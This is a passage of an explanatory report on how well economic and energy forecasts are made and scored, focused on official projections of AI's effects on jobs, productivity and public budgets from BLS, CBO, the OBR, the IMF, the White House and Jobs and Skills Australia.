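Combining forecasts helps when their errors differ. Automation scores and BLS projections together explained more of the change in American occupations in the 2010s than either did alone. Averaging helps much less when forecasters share an assumption. Every solar projection that Way and colleagues examined underestimated how fast costs would fall, so any average of them would have underestimated it too.

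Wagenvoort's thesis combined growth curves with 1,837 scenarios from the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The scenarios show what policies could achieve but carry no probabilities, so Wagenvoort gave more weight to those whose solar and wind growth is likely according to the curves. With this weighting, the world typically reaches net-zero emissions in 2068, and the chance of getting there before 2050 is 10%.

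Weighting changes how much each scenario counts but can't add new ones. The typical scenario has 7,700 TWh of solar power in 2050, a tenth of the growth-curve forecast, and even the highest scenario is near the bottom of the forecast's range. The 2068 date therefore comes from the scenarios closest to the forecast, and even these may have too little solar power.

### Scoring on a schedule

BLS has the most regular system for scoring its forecasts. Since its 2012–22 evaluation, it has used a standard set of tests, each of which compares its forecasts with a naive benchmark. For the economy as a whole, the benchmark extends the previous ten years' growth in potential output, an estimate of what the economy could produce at full capacity. BLS says its model should beat the benchmark on most variables.

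For 2014–24, the BLS projections beat the benchmark for 13 of the 22 major occupational groups. The worst relative result was for healthcare support workers, whose share of jobs changed by only 0.02 points, while the projection missed by 0.46. BLS was right about which occupations would grow faster than the economy 57% of the time for 2006–16 and 52% of the time for 2008–18.

Regular scoring helps users judge how much to rely on a projection, but it has not clearly improved BLS projections, partly because the results come ten years after each projection is made. By then the economy has changed, and often the method has too. An agency can also cancel the scoring in a year when its projections did badly. Outsiders can do the scoring if the agency publishes its old projections in a usable form, as EIA now does.

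### Planning for several outcomes

Planners can also stop relying on one number and choose a plan that works tolerably well across many. In an invented example, a utility expects new data centres to need 6 GW, but the true figure could be 2 or 10. Building costs $2 billion per GW now, or $2.5 billion per GW if the utility waits, and each GW of unmet demand costs $4 billion. The table gives the total cost of three plans in billions of dollars:

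| Plan | 2 GW needed | 6 GW needed | 10 GW needed | Most it could overspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build 6 GW now | 12 | 12 | 28 | 8 |
| Build 10 GW now | 20 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Build 2 GW now, add more if needed | 4 | 14 | 24 | 4 |

The last column compares each plan's cost with what the utility would have spent had it known demand in advance. Building in stages costs $2 billion more than building 6 GW if the forecast is right, but saves $8 billion or $4 billion if the forecast is wrong. This advantage disappears if the utility can't add capacity quickly and demand goes unmet for years.

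Kaack and colleagues recommend publishing scenarios alongside ranges built from past errors, because scenarios show how the assumptions lead to the results. EIA calls its 2026 outlook a set of tools for "alternative futures analysis". But scenarios cover only the futures that someone chose to model. Kaack and colleagues found that EIA's range varied greatly in width from one outlook to the next and tended to be wider when the agency ran more cases.

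The 2026 outlook has the same weakness. An extract published by REGlobal shows electricity use growing by 0.9% to 1.6% a year to 2050, below the recent 2.1%. A slowdown is quite possible, but a utility that tested its plans only against this range would not know how they would perform if the recent growth continued.

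## Official forecasts of AI's economic effects

Almost all official forecasts of AI's economic effects have target years in the 2030s or later, so nobody can yet measure their accuracy. Readers can still examine how each agency modeled AI and whether it repeated assumptions that made older forecasts wrong. The main forecasts come from BLS, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the White House's economic advisers, Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency that studies the workforce. BLS gives the most detail about jobs and is the most open about its assumptions.

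### The BLS projections for 2025 to 2035

In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected that the number of jobs in the United States would grow by 5.9 million, or 3.5%, between 2025 and 2035, to 176.2 million. The number grew by 10.9% over the previous ten years. AI explains little of the projected slowdown, because BLS derives total employment mainly from the labour force, which is growing slowly as the population ages.

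AI's effects appear in the mix of jobs. These are the projected ten-year changes for some occupational groups in the two latest editions:

| Group | 2024–34 edition | 2025–35 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare support | +12.4% | +13.3% |
| Life, physical and social science | +5.0% | +7.5% |
| Computer and mathematical | +10.1% | +7.3% |
| All occupations | +3.1% | +3.5% |
| Production | −1.1% | −0.4% |
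| Sales | −2.0% | −1.4% |
| Office and administrative support | −3.9% | −4.0% |

BLS expects AI to create work for data scientists, whose employment it projects will grow by 34.6%, and for companies that run data centres, where it projects growth of 25.1%. It expects AI to reduce demand for some office, sales and design workers. BLS made its largest revision to computer and mathematical occupations, which it now expects to gain roughly 150,000 fewer jobs than it projected a year earlier. It gave no reason for the cut in its August announcement.

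The BLS projection for office work looks too cautious. BLS projects a loss of 752,100 office jobs, which would reduce their share of employment from about 11.0% to 10.2%. The share fell by 2.1 points between 2014 and 2024, more than twice as much, even though generative AI arrived only near the end of that decade. Another 2.1-point fall would leave about 2.2 million fewer office jobs in 2035 than BLS projects.

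TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that BLS projects a loss of 141,800 customer service representative jobs, or 5%, by 2035. According to Gizmodo, BLS survey data show a loss of 130,180 in the year to May 2025. The projected loss for the whole decade is only about 9% larger than the loss in that one year, though the two figures come from different data series and one year is a short record.

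### The assumption about technological progress

BLS assumes that productivity and technology will advance as they have in the past. BLS's *Labor supply and factors affecting productivity* (2025), a table from the previous edition, shows output per hour in private non-farm business growing by 1.7% a year from 2024 to 2034, the same rate as from 2014 to 2024. BLS warns that if technology advances much faster than it has in the past, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

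Despite the warning, BLS has not changed its method. Its *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 30 November 2026, now uses the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", but still includes the assumption that technology will progress at its past pace.

BLS says that faster productivity growth would not change its job projections at all if it were equal in every industry. The reason is simple arithmetic:

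jobs in an industry = the industry's output ÷ output per worker

Take an invented economy with 100 workers in two industries, where AI makes every worker 50% more productive:

| Industry | Output before | Jobs before | Output after | Jobs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | $6 million | 60 | $9 million | 60 |
| Care | $2 million | 40 | $3 million | 40 |

Full employment keeps all 100 people at work, so total output rises by 50%. If customers spend their extra income in the same proportions as before, each industry sells 50% more. Since each worker also produces 50% more, each industry needs the same number of workers as before.

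Both conditions could fail. If customers bought only 20% more of everything, the formula would give 80 jobs, and 20 people would be out of work. BLS's full-employment assumption rules out such unemployment. If customers spent most of their extra income on care, jobs would move from manufacturing to care even though productivity rose equally in both.

Unequal gains move jobs directly. Suppose AI doubles productivity in one industry with 1 million workers, and lower prices raise its sales by 20%:

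jobs afterwards = 1,000,000 × 1.2 ÷ 2 = 600,000

The industry loses 40% of its jobs, and it would have to double its sales to keep them all. In the BLS framework, the 400,000 people who lose their jobs find work elsewhere. They would add only 0.24% to the 169 million jobs in other industries, so those industries' projections would barely change. The framework does not calculate how long these people take to find new jobs or what the jobs pay.

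AI can change the mix of staff within an industry as well as its productivity, and the two effects multiply. If productivity gains cut an industry from 1 million jobs to 600,000, and AI also cut clerks' share of those jobs from 10% to 5%, the number of clerks would fall from 100,000 to 30,000. An analyst who foresaw only the change in share would project 50,000 clerks, and one who foresaw only the change in productivity would project 60,000.

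BLS says its methods could handle unequal productivity gains between industries, but that it has no data on how AI's effects on productivity differ between them, so any adjustment would be "highly speculative". That is a good reason to keep a guess out of the central projection, but a weaker reason not to publish side cases like those in EIA's energy outlooks.

### How analysts adjust for AI

*Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) describes two earlier decisions about whether to adjust a projection for a new technology. In the early 2000s, when digital cameras were replacing film, BLS analysts projected that the number of photographic process workers would fall by 23.6% from 2004 to 2014, although past data showed no decline. In the 2010s, they made no adjustment for self-driving trucks because they thought regulation and safety concerns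 would delay adoption. The number of heavy truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023.

Machovec and colleagues present both decisions as successes. The decision about trucks was right. The analysts also correctly projected a decline in photographic workers, but the number fell by 67%, from 86,300 to 28,800. This was almost three times the projected loss, even though the analysts had already recognised the technology and its effect. Heppner found errors of about that size in the mix of jobs as a whole.

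In June 2024, the analysts judged that the timing and scale of many of generative AI's effects were too uncertain to include. They projected that the number of software developers would grow by 17.9% from 2023 to 2033, because AI might increase demand for software by making it cheaper. They saw no clear evidence that productivity gains would outweigh this. They expected the number of lawyers to grow by 5.2%, since someone must check what AI writes. They projected a 4.4% fall in the number of insurance claims adjusters, because AI can estimate damage from photographs.

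Such judgements can reverse within a year. BLS analysts expected the spread of AI to increase demand for database administrators and projected that their number would grow by 8.2%. In the next edition, BLS lowered the occupation's projected share of jobs because software was automating some of its tasks and other staff were taking over the rest. Both arguments are plausible, and the analysts had little data to help them choose.

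### AI exposure categories

With the new projections BLS published a separate ranking of 831 occupations by AI exposure. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* describes how the agency combined five outside sources:

| Source | What it measures | Date of AI data |
|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Whether survey respondents link ten AI applications to the abilities a job needs | 2020 |
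| Eloundou and colleagues | Whether experts, and the model GPT-4, think a language model could at least halve the time a task takes | 2023 |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | A similar question, put to the model GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 |
| Anthropic | Work tasks for which people use its model Claude | 2025 |
| Microsoft | Work activities for which people use its assistant Copilot | Mostly 2024 |

BLS first converted each source's scores to percentile ranks, which show what share of occupations scored lower. It then took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two ranks based on observed use. For example, an occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.55 and observed ranks of 0.70 and 0.40 would have medians of 0.80 and 0.55. Finally, a clustering algorithm grouped occupations with similar pairs of medians into four categories: low, moderate, high and very high.

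TechInformed counts 206 occupations in the top category, about a quarter of the total. BLS projects that employment will grow by almost 4% for web developers and shrink for customer service representatives, though both are in this category. They can share a category because BLS counts tasks that AI helps people do together with tasks that it takes over. BLS says that a category is not a forecast of jobs, wages or adoption, a clearer warning than most readers got with the older automation scores.

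The categories cannot show improvements in AI. The theoretical sources reflect models available no later than mid-2023, three years before BLS published the ranking, and most of the sources leave out image and video generation. Percentile ranks also compare occupations only with one another, so no rank would change if AI became able to do twice as much of the work in every occupation. The observed sources are newer, but they draw on early users of Claude and Copilot, who may not be typical workers.

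### Budget forecasts in the United States and Britain

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares economic and budget projections for the US Congress. Its forecast of economic growth, which it uses to project tax revenue, takes AI into account. CBO expects productivity to grow faster as more firms adopt generative AI, while an ageing population slows the growth of the workforce. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that the economy will grow by an average of 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036.

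AEI, a Washington think tank, reports that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) adds only 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth for AI between 2026 and 2036, which makes the economy about 1% larger after ten years. If CBO had assumed 0.5 points, its forecast for the 2036 economy would be about 4% larger still. With taxes at 17.8% of GDP, as CBO projects, forecast revenue that year would be roughly $330 billion higher, about a tenth of the projected deficit of $3.1 trillion.

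Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told Columbia Gorge News that a forecast made now should include a boost larger than 0.1 points, but that nobody can know the right number. Lawder and Cowan reported for Reuters that the 0.1-point estimate undercuts the Trump administration's argument that AI's productivity gains justify lower interest rates.

The OBR, which produces the British government's official budget forecasts, calls its central figures forecasts, not projections, and means them as its best estimate. *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* (Moore) reports that in November 2025 the OBR forecast that productivity growth would rise from 0.7% in 2026 to 1.0% in 2030. According to Resultsense (2025), a consultancy, the OBR expects that by 2030 AI will have raised productivity growth by 0.2 points. If the two figures measure the same thing, AI accounts for about two-thirds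 of the forecast improvement.

In its latest *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, the OBR left its medium-term forecast for total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, unchanged from March. It also estimated that government borrowing would be up to £50 billion lower if productivity growth were half a percentage point higher than forecast, or £40 billion higher if it were half a point lower. By comparison, the OBR expects the government to meet its main borrowing rule in 2029–30 with only £15 billion to spare.

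The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) bases its forecast ranges on its own past errors, the method that Kaack and colleagues recommend for energy forecasts. It gives a one-in-five chance that the British economy will grow by more than 2¼% in 2027 and a similar chance that it will shrink. These ranges account for AI only to the extent that its effects resemble past surprises.

The OBR's five-year forecasts also end too soon to capture much of AI's possible effect. AllMind's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour*, a market-news summary, gives the OBR's upper estimate as 0.8 points of extra productivity growth over the next decade, mostly in the second half. The OBR's long-term projections cover 50 years, with productivity growth averaging 1.4% a year, but its *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) describes them as illustrations of pressures on the budget, not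 forecasts. In the baseline projection, health spending rises from 8% to 13% of GDP by 2075. If new technology made health care more productive, or governments held costs down, it would reach only about 9%.

### The IMF, the White House and Australia

The IMF put AI's possible gains outside its central forecast. In its *World Economic Outlook Update* of January 2026, it estimated that AI could add up to 0.3 percentage points to world growth in 2026 and between 0.1 and 0.8 points a year in the medium term, depending on how fast firms adopt it and how well prepared countries are. Over ten years, the medium-term gains would make the world economy between 1% and about 8% larger. The IMF also warned that a fall in the share prices of AI companies could reduce growth.

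The White House's Council of Economic Advisers is more optimistic. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026), it compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled far ahead of others. AEI reports that the administration expects economic growth of 3.0% a year, against CBO's 1.8%. After ten years, that difference would make the economy about 12% larger. AI is only one possible reason for the gap, and the totals do not show how much growth each side attributes to AI.

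Jobs and Skills Australia came closest to simulating AI's effects on employment. Its report *Our Gen AI Transition* (August 2025) used a model of the whole Australian economy to compare several speeds of generative AI adoption with a future without the technology. The model projected that employment would grow more slowly at first than without AI, and faster later. By 2050, it projected job losses for clerks, receptionists and bookkeepers, and gains for cleaners and construction labourers.

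Unlike an exposure score, a model of this kind can represent how a fall in the cost of clerical work lowers prices and how the money customers save creates jobs elsewhere. But such models usually assume that wages adjust until most people who want work have it, so the recovery in employment follows partly from this assumption. Its speed depends on how quickly the modellers let wages and workers adjust.

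### Checking for known errors

All six forecasts contain some of the weaknesses that caused errors in older ones:

| Forecaster | How AI enters | What is missing or fixed | Range | Date for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLS | Past pace of technology, with changes for some occupations | Unemployment; unequal gains between industries | None | 2035 |
| CBO | 0.1 points of productivity growth a year | Current law | For the whole economy | Yearly to 2036 |
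| OBR | 0.2 points of productivity growth by 2030 | Effects after five years | From past errors | Yearly to 2031–32 |
| IMF | 0.1–0.8 points of growth a year | Left out of the central forecast | The estimate is a range | 2026, then "medium term" |
| White House | One possible cause of 3.0% growth | AI's separate contribution | One figure | Yearly |
| Jobs and Skills Australia | Several speeds of adoption | Long-run unemployment mostly ruled out | Scenarios | 2050 |

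The BLS figures largely omit new kinds of work. The agency's list of occupations dates from 2018, so it has no separate entry for an occupation that generative AI has created, just as earlier lists had none for data scientists.

Several forecasts treat the pace of technological progress as fixed, or as a number that analysts choose before running the model. AI could change that pace by doing research, but none of the American or British models calculates this effect. Their ranges don't make up for this omission. The OBR tests a change of half a point in either direction, which is smaller than the upper estimate it reports for AI alone, though much of that effect would come after the forecast ends.

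Testing the AI part of a forecast requires more than a date on which to score it. BLS says that its projections combine all influences on jobs and cannot isolate one technology. It also publishes figures only for the final year, so in 2028 there will be no official projection for that year to compare with the number of office workers. CBO's growth figures can be scored every year, but other influences on productivity would easily hide a boost of 0.1 percentage points. Australia's simulation separates AI's effect by including a run without the technology, but nobody will be able to check that run against a real Australia without generative AI in 2050.

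### The dispute over speed

BLS's central assumption is that AI will spread as gradually as earlier technologies did. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, this assumption has generally held up well, partly because employers and workers need time to fit new tools into their work.

Economic data up to mid-2026 support that view. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI little or not at all. Its effects on employment so far appeared small and mixed, and its effects on overall productivity also appeared small. The researchers thought that the recent pickup in productivity growth probably had causes that predated generative AI.

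CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* makes a similar argument. Output per hour grew by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms used their workers and machines, grew by only 0.07%. Total factor productivity also excludes growth that comes from giving workers more equipment, and companies have been buying a lot of computing equipment, so harder use of existing resources explains only part of the gap. Even so, a figure near zero is hard to reconcile with a large effect from AI so far.

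The record of past projections is less reassuring than supporters of the gradual view suggest. Baker notes that BLS projected 18.9 million new jobs for the decade from 2004, but the economy added 7.2 million. For 2014–24, BLS projected too few jobs. The financial crisis caused much of the first error and immigration much of the second, so neither is evidence that technology moved faster than BLS assumed. Projections of the mix of jobs are better evidence, and on those BLS has done only slightly better than assuming no change.

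The opposing view is that AI differs from earlier technologies because it can do research. Past progress depended on the number of researchers and how fast they could work. If AI takes over part of that work, it could speed up the development of other technologies, including better AI, and a model fitted to past data would not account for the change.

In "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier", published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents, working unaided, completed 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

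A simple calculation shows what such a change could mean for the speed of research. Suppose a laboratory's work consisted entirely of tasks like these, and the successful ones took no staff time:

work completed by the same staff = 1 ÷ (1 − share that agents complete)

With agents, the staff would complete 1.30 times as much work as without them at the March success rate, and 1.85 times as much at the October rate. The true gain is probably smaller, because people have to check the agents' work, many research tasks take much longer than four hours, and experiments have to wait for computing power. Further improvement matters a great deal because, by the same calculation, the staff would complete ten times as much work at a success rate of 90%.

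Carollo and colleagues examined how much ordinary firms used AI, while OpenAI measured what agents could do inside a company that builds them. Both can be right, and if they are, the effect on jobs in 2035 depends on how long other firms take to catch up. Low use today is weak evidence of how long that will take, as low use of microcomputers was in 1980.

The gradual view has better evidence for the next year or two, but assuming a historical pace through 2035 is much harder to defend. BLS's record contains no technology that could do a growing share of research. The rate that OpenAI reported doubled in seven months, which is shorter than the interval between editions of the BLS projections. BLS could keep its present baseline and add a case with faster progress, to show users which occupations' projections depend most on the assumed pace.

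### Effects that official models do not simulate

None of the six forecasts simulates the social effects that could follow from rapid change, most obviously prolonged unemployment. BLS excludes it by assumption, and CBO projects that the unemployment rate will fall from 4.6% in 2026 to 4.2% in 2032. The models therefore cannot estimate how prolonged unemployment would affect people's health, families or home towns, or how the resulting loss of spending would affect other employers.

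The loss of first jobs is less visible because employers can shrink a workforce slowly without dismissing anyone, by not replacing people who leave. If 5% of America's 18.8 million office workers left the occupation each year, about 940,000 would leave in one year, more than the total loss that BLS projects for the decade. Most of the burden of not replacing them would fall on young people looking for office work. Fewer of them would gain the experience that senior jobs require, so employers might run short of experienced staff years later.

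The division of income between workers and owners also affects tax receipts. The OBR's July 2026 report discusses how AI might change both labour's share of income and tax receipts. Suppose a government collects 35p in tax from each pound of wages and 25p from each pound of profit. If AI moved income equal to 5% of GDP from wages to profits, tax receipts would fall by 0.5% of GDP. In Britain that would be about £15 billion a year, as large as the government's margin against its main borrowing rule.

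Governments would also spend money responding to disruption. One author of a paper on AI and the budget told Columbia Gorge News that faster growth could improve the public finances if the government did nothing about the disruption, but did not expect that to happen. Bove (2026), in *AI could wipe $2.2 trillion off the national debt*, lists other effects that could cancel the savings. If AI helps people live longer, pensions and health care will cost more. A shrinking labour force would reduce tax receipts, and an AI arms race would raise military spending.

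Economic models leave out other possible effects of AI. Pupils may learn less if AI does their schoolwork, and people may come to rely on AI for companionship. Easily produced, persuasive text could weaken trust in news and elections. Criminals could use AI for fraud and cyberattacks, and control of the most capable systems could give a few companies or governments unusual power. Some of these effects would also affect the economy. A serious cyberattack could interrupt production, and poorer schooling would lower the productivity of the workforce that BLS and CBO project for the 2030s.
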